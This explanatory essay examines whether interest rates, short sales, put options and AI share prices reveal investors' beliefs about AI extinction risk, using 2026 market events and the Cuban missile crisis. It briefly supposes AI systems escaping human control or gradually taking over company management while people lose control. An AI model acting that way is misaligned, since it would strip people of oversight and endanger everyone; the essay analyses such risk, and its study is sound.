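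The seller may have to wait years for other investors to change their minds, while keeping money set aside as security. If yields first fall by one percentage point, the bond's price rises by 22%, and the seller may have to abandon the bet. If AI kills everyone before yields rise, there is no profit to collect. Chow and colleagues reply that this last problem arises only if an AI takeover is so sudden that investors have no time to notice it. But even if they notice, the profit is worth much less to someone with only a few months to spend it.

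A bet can avoid this problem if the person who expects doom receives the money first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

The money doubles in 13 years, so Caplan's annual return after inflation is:

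(200 ÷ 100)^(1/13) − 1 = 5.5%

Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is a loan at a real interest rate of 5.5%. Yudkowsky can spend the money now and repays it with interest unless AI kills everyone. An ordinary bank loan has the same effect, even though it has no extinction clause. If he could have borrowed from a bank at a real rate below 5.5%, that would have been a better way to bet on doom.

Suppose a borrower discounts the future by 2% a year for reasons other than extinction risk. The terms are worthwhile for him if he puts the chance that AI will end the world before 2030 above 35%, or about 3.3% a year. The interest-rate rule gives almost the same answer, since 2% plus 3.3% is close to 5.5%.

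The 5.5% is not an exact measure of what either man believed. Caplan had to consider that Yudkowsky might die, go bankrupt or refuse to pay. If he thought there was a 20% chance of this, his expected return was 3.7% a year. With $100 at stake, both may have cared more about making a public point than about the money.

In an example from Chow and colleagues, a borrower thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and otherwise expects the same income as now. If he borrows $10 at a real rate of zero, he expects to repay only $5 on average, so he would accept any rate up to 100%. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who hold such views could borrow now to pay for AI safety research, without waiting for the market to agree with them. They would have to spend the money before the catastrophe to gain anything from it.

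Someone with steady consumption who discounts the future by 1% a year out of impatience and believes in a 3% annual extinction risk would borrow only at a real interest rate below about 4%. The US government can borrow for less than that, but people without a house or other collateral usually cannot. Most people who hold this belief can therefore act on it mainly by saving less or selling any bonds they own, which limits how far they can push up interest rates.

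## What AI share prices can and cannot say about AI risk

People who fear that AI will kill everyone could bet against shares, but few seem to. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen tells worried readers that bets against the market "reveal your true soul". He suspects that those who place no such bets expect, deep down, that AI won't be so bad. A broader version of the argument is that investors as a whole cannot be expecting a catastrophe, because AI shares have traded near record highs.

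### Selling short in each state

To short a share, an investor borrows it, sells it, and gains if she can later buy it back for less, as in the bet against government bonds.

Suppose most investors never think about extinction. They see a 75% chance that AI thrives, which would make a share in an AI company worth $150 next year, and a 25% chance that AI disappoints, which would make it worth $50. If we ignore interest and any extra return for risk, they will pay $125. One investor agrees with them about AI's prospects if humanity survives, but she sees a 20% chance that AI kills everyone within the year. She estimates that the share is worth $100, so she sells it short at $125.

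| State | Her probability | Share price next year | Result of the short sale | Part of her expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI thrives | 60% | $150 | Loses $25 | −$15 |
| AI disappoints | 20% | $50 | Gains $75 | +$15 |
| Everyone dies | 20% | None | Nobody collects | $0 |
| Total | 100% | | | $0 |

A short seller who sells a borrowed share for $125 expects to gain nothing, even if she is right that it is overpriced. On paper the sale is worth $25 to her on average, but all of that comes from the 20% chance of extinction, when she would keep the $125 and never have to return the share. She could benefit only by spending the money beforehand, and brokers normally hold it as security. If other investors already allowed for the extinction risk, the price would be $100, and she would lose $20 on average by selling short.

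Cowen quotes a version of this objection from the writer Tom Chivers. Chivers thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, so selling short would be a terrible idea. He also thinks AI might kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless.

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the columnist Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in Nvidia. Some favour options that pay off if the whole stock market soars. They expect AI to become extremely powerful and think this might kill everyone, but only the first belief matters much to an investor. In financial terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias concedes that it is a little embarrassing for them that their view is so hard to distinguish from optimism.

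### What survives of the argument

In reply to Chivers, Cowen suggests keeping most of one's money in shares and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. Cowen recommends puts with a fixed price far below today's market price, which are cheap and pay off only in a crash. He argues that many AI disasters would include a period of great alarm, when the owner could cash in well before everyone died.

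Whether a put option on AI shares is a good bet depends on the chance of an alarm about AI risk that drives the shares down. Suppose shares trade at $100, and a one-year put that lets the buyer sell a share for $60 costs $1. If an alarm drives shares down to $30, the put is worth $30. The buyer breaks even on average if the chance of an alarm during the year is 1 in 30, or about 3.3%.

Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction over the next decade, or about 1% a year, would get back an average of about 30 cents for each $1 spent on these puts, even if extinction always came with a long warning. If she also sees a 3% annual chance of an AI disaster that crashes the market but leaves survivors, the average return rises to $1.20 and the puts are worth buying. Cowen's advice is therefore more useful to people who fear survivable disasters than to people who fear a sudden end, and the second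 group's failure to follow it reveals little about their beliefs.

Share prices can serve as a warning of AI risk only if alarm about that risk lowers them. If AI systems gradually took over managing companies, profits and share prices might keep rising while people lost control.

Part of Cowen's argument still holds. If enough investors came to expect extinction, some would sell their shares to spend the money while they could, and prices would fall first. If other investors came to accept even a 10% risk, the share in the example would fall from $125 to $112.50, and the woman could buy it back for a gain of $12.50. Stable prices are therefore evidence that the people who own most of the world's wealth do not expect extinction soon.

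AI share prices are better evidence of what investors believe about extinction risk than of whether they are right. When a share is overpriced for an ordinary reason, such as false accounts, traders who know the truth can sell it short and profit when the truth comes out. Their selling pushes the price towards its proper level. But a trader who knows the true extinction risk profits only if others come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

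### Why a rising price is ambiguous

Even when investors allow for extinction, a share price combines the risk of extinction with the company's value if extinction doesn't happen. Suppose an AI company has a survival value, V, of $1 trillion and the extinction risk, δ, is 10%. Its market value, (1 − δ)V, is then $900 billion. The table shows several ways that market value could change.

| | Extinction risk (δ) | Survival value (V) | Market value |
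|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | $1,000 billion | $900 billion |
| AI becomes much safer | 1% | $1,000 billion | $990 billion |
| AI becomes more dangerous and more profitable | 20% | $1,238 billion | $990 billion |
| AI becomes far more dangerous and far more profitable | 50% | $1,980 billion | $990 billion |
| AI companies slow down to improve safety | 5% | $853 billion | $810 billion |

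In the middle three rows the company's market value rises by the same 10%, although the risk of extinction is 1% in one of them and 50% in another. In the last row its market value falls although people are safer, because slower development costs the company more than the lower risk is worth to its shareholders.

Interest rates can't settle which of these has happened, because faster growth and a higher risk of extinction both tend to raise them.

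### AI shares as insurance against AI

A high price for AI shares can even reflect fear of AI. In Chen's model, a singularity raises the economy's total consumption by half but halves the typical investor's share of it, leaving him with a quarter less to consume. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. At the model's risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the investor after the singularity as before it. He will therefore pay more for AI shares, which partly make up for his lost wages.

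| Annual chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that kill everyone | Price of AI shares ÷ annual dividends | Price of other shares ÷ annual dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | None | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.8% | None | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1.0% | None | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0% | 1 in 10 | 23.2 | 12.6 |
| 1.0% | 1 in 5 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a singularity each year. If no singularity is fatal, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. If one in five is fatal, they cost only 1.7 times as much, because AI shares insure against a singularity only for investors who survive it.

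An economist who saw only AI share prices could not infer the risk of extinction from them. A 0.8% annual chance of a singularity that never kills anyone gives almost the same prices as a 1% annual chance of one that kills everyone a fifth of the time. Yet the risk of extinction over 30 years is zero in the first case and about 6% in the second.

There is little evidence that real investors behave this way. The paper cites the Nasdaq share index, which contains many technology companies and has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. It also notes that faster profit growth explains part of this, and that both indexes mix AI companies with others. The model is also very sensitive to its assumptions. If a singularity multiplied output by ten but halved the investor's consumption, he would want the insurance so badly that AI shares would have no finite price.

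The premium also depends on investors being unable to buy the stakes of founders and other private owners. When an AI company sells shares to the public, it weakens that barrier slightly. The model therefore implies that a large listing could lower the price of other AI shares, even without any news about AI risk.

### Testing whether investors price AI risk

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) looks for AI risk in the differences between companies' returns. Shen searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained at least one term from a list about AI and one from a list about risk. These articles made up 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025.

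A statistical program sorted the articles into 18 themes. Shen kept 14 and matched them to the seven kinds of harm in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers. Only four of the seven produced a usable daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

For each company, Shen estimated how strongly its shares moved with unexpected changes in each measure, then tested whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns, which would mean that investors demand extra return for bearing that risk. Only the misinformation measure passed this test reliably. Shares that did well when it rose earned about half a percentage point a month more than shares that did badly, after allowing for other known influences on returns. The result was statistically significant in all 30 versions of the main test.

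The name of this measure is misleading. Its largest peaks came from news about regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen therefore suggests that a rise signals clearer government policy, and that investors want higher returns for holding shares that do badly when policy is uncertain. This reading is reasonable, but it means the one risk that passed the test may have little to do with harm from false information.

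The study found no usable measure for the category covering failures of AI systems, which would include an AI escaping human control. News from a longer period might provide one, but the main problem would remain, because Shen's method compares shares with one another, and extinction would destroy them all and leave nobody to earn a premium. At most, such a test could detect fear of extinction, if frightening news hurt some companies more than others.

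### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, several current and former Anthropic employees publicly warned about the danger of AI (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). One of them, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from the company. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% a "not unreasonable" estimate (Semafor, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

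The pricing formula shows how far shares should have fallen if every investor had suddenly adopted Hubinger's figure. At an interest rate of 5%, going from no risk to a 10% risk spread over ten years lowers the share price of a company that pays the same dividend forever by about 8%. If the company will earn most of its profits later, the fall would be closer to 10%.

The S&P 500 fell 1.6% from Tuesday to Thursday and regained about half of that on Friday. Even if the warnings had caused the whole fall, its size would be consistent with investors moving only a fifth of the way towards Hubinger's estimate. Market reports attributed the falls to other causes. WGAU's *Oil prices keep rising and weigh on Wall Street* (2026) attributes Tuesday's to fighting in the war with Iran, and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) attributes Thursday's to oil prices and rising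 bond yields.

The warnings were also not entirely new. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. If investors had already taken such views into account, one more warning should hardly move prices. Lichtenberg cautions that people may repeat an alarming claim because others are repeating it, so Coxon's huge audience doesn't make his warning more credible than earlier ones.

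Analysts were mostly unconcerned. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P says that the end of civilisation doesn't come up in meetings with investors. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the danger could even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. In the formula, news that raises δ would then also raise V. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise observes that warnings of extinction advertise the technology's power.

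Others quoted in the Axios article saw risks to investors, though not from extinction. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some shareholders feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried more about a costly failure like the faulty update that wiped out much of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike.

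Investors may also have simply failed to react to a danger they had never experienced. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, argues that people judge risks by the feelings they provoke, and that a bare probability of extinction provokes very little feeling. If so, the market's calm is a result of human psychology and provides almost no evidence about AI.

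Investors do react to AI dangers that would leave them alive but poorer. Early in 2026 the research firm Citrini published a scenario in which capable AI agents disrupt the economy by 2028 and share prices fall. According to *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, the scenario alarmed people enough that it seems to have moved the market directly. Software companies also lost a lot of value around that time because investors feared that AI would replace their products, as Duncan Weldon recalls in Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). By September, he writes, the main worries were that AI shares were overpriced and that too much of the economy depended on them.

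### The call to slow down

Prices moved more after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on Saturday 12 September for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, reports these changes on the following Monday:

| | Business | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
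| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | Rockets and AI | −2.0% |
| S&P 500 | Large American companies | −0.5% |
| Adobe | Software | +5.3% |
| Intuit | Software | +5.5% |
| Autodesk | Software | +7.8% |

A higher risk of extinction would have lowered all these share prices, and by similar percentages unless it also changed the companies' prospects in futures where people survive. Instead, more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. An expected slowdown in AI fits this pattern much better, because chipmakers would sell less and software companies would have longer before AI competitors caught up. Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet also rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it.

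If investors believed that the slowdown would happen and would make AI safer, Nvidia's shares fell because of news that was good for humanity. But other news that day makes even this reading uncertain. Altman had said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public, which would delay a large payment to SoftBank. Oil came close to $110 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly reached 5%. Two days later, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and the Dow Jones index fell 631 points (Dittman, 2026, *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates*).

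Nvidia had also been falling before Amodei called for a slowdown. 第一财经's *"AI减速论"砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report, puts its loss over the five trading days to 14 September at 8.3%. About 5 points of that came in the four days before the call. The staff warnings came during those four days, but some investors may have been taking profits after Nvidia's 8.7% one-day jump in late August.

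The fall did not last. The Nasdaq index closed at a record on 22 September, and analysts expected profits at S&P 500 companies to be nearly 29% higher than a year earlier, according to *Wall Street holds near its record after Brent oil falls below $100* (Choe, 2026). The S&P 500 set a record in early October.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, about two months after its staff warned of extinction. Demand was strong enough that the company sold them at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* that they opened at $111.50 and reached $115.10 before closing at $97.17.

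The sale shows that many investors were willing to buy shares in a company that had warned them about existential risk, but not how much the warning lowered the price. The prospectus had been public for weeks before trading began, so buyers had already read it or ignored it. Nobody can measure how the staff warnings affected the share price either, because Anthropic had no public share price before September.

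The later price swings were too large for extinction risk to explain. On 24 November the shares fell to $76, a third below their peak, and the cause was not immediately clear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). If extinction risk alone had caused that fall, humanity's chance of survival would have dropped by a third in four trading days. A one-point change in extinction risk would move the price by about 1%, too little to notice among swings this large.

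Several other things were happening to AI companies at the time:

- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before the listing. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, also mentions worries about the debt behind data centres, and the election of a Congress whose incoming leaders had campaigned against building them.
- The whole market was weak. The Nasdaq index fell 2.3% on the day Anthropic's shares rose 17%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).
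- On 20 November Anthropic fell 8.5%, but Nvidia fell about 14% and its rival AMD about 13%. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic's $83 IPO*, links the sell-off to a reported investigation of Nvidia's accounts and to doubts about whether AI earns enough to pay for its equipment.
- Companies usually sell new shares for less than they expect them to trade at, so a rise on the first day is normal.

### Share prices in the Cuban missile crisis

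Investors have stayed calm during a possible catastrophe before. On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Dow Jones index fell by about 2% the next day and rose by more than 3% the day after. By the end of the year it was more than 10% above its level before the speech. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviets would have gone all the way to war at between one in three and even.

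If a nuclear war would have made American shares worthless, a 2% fall is consistent with a rise of two percentage points in the risk of war. Investors may have thought war much less likely than Kennedy did, and they knew less about the negotiations. But selling would have done them little good even if they had shared his view. An investor who sold everything on 23 October would have had at most a few days to spend the money if the war came, and would have had to buy the shares back at a higher price if it didn't.

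Berezin used the same reasoning in 2022 when he advised staying in shares despite the 10% risk he saw. If a missile is on its way, he wrote, "the size and composition of your portfolio becomes irrelevant". By his figures, shares that fully reflected the danger would trade at 90% of their value without it, and would rise by about 11% if it passed.

Buiter's reply in Daily Maverick depends on whether share prices reflected the danger. If investors were ignoring it, the price was already V, and peace would bring no such gain. Investors might also notice the risk without a war. Shares could then fall by 10% while everyone was still alive, and short sellers would profit. Buiter therefore thought short selling could be prudent even when nobody can insure against the danger.

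American shares fell over the following year, but mainly because of inflation and rising interest rates. The outcome doesn't show whether investors had underestimated the risk of nuclear war or Berezin's 10% estimate was far too high.

### Why price records contain only recoveries

Shares have recovered after every past nuclear scare, but an investor could only have studied that record in a world where nuclear war did not happen. If he concludes from it that selling during a scare is a mistake, he is making an error that economists call survivorship bias.

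In *Survival* (1995), Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Stephen Ross described how survivorship bias affects share prices. Researchers usually study markets that have lasted, which makes risky markets look better than they were. Suppose shares in two countries each return 5% a year on average, including total losses. In one country nothing ever goes badly wrong. In the other there is a 2% chance each year that a revolution wipes out the stock market, so shares must return about 7.1% in the years without one. The second market has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. If it does, its records show a higher return than the first market's and no sign of the danger.

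The bias also makes frightened investors look irrational. Suppose a crisis has a 20% chance of destroying the market, and shares will be worth $125 if it passes. Ignoring interest, $100 is a fair price during the crisis. If the market survives, its records will show a 25% rise, and a historian may conclude that investors panicked.

Historians can correct the error for revolutions. The Russian stock market closed in 1917 and shareholders lost everything, but people elsewhere remembered, so a careful study can include the loss in its average. After an extinction, nobody would be left to do the study. Suppose humanity went through five crises, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. It would have a 59% chance of surviving all five. If it did, its records would show that shares recovered all five times, just as they would if there had been no danger.

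Under the ordinary rules of probability, surviving five crises is some evidence that they were harmless. The evidence is weak because there was a 59% chance of surviving all five even if they were dangerous, and philosophers dispute whether people may count their own survival as evidence at all. Near misses, such as false alarms in missile warning systems, are more informative because people live to record them whether or not the danger was great.
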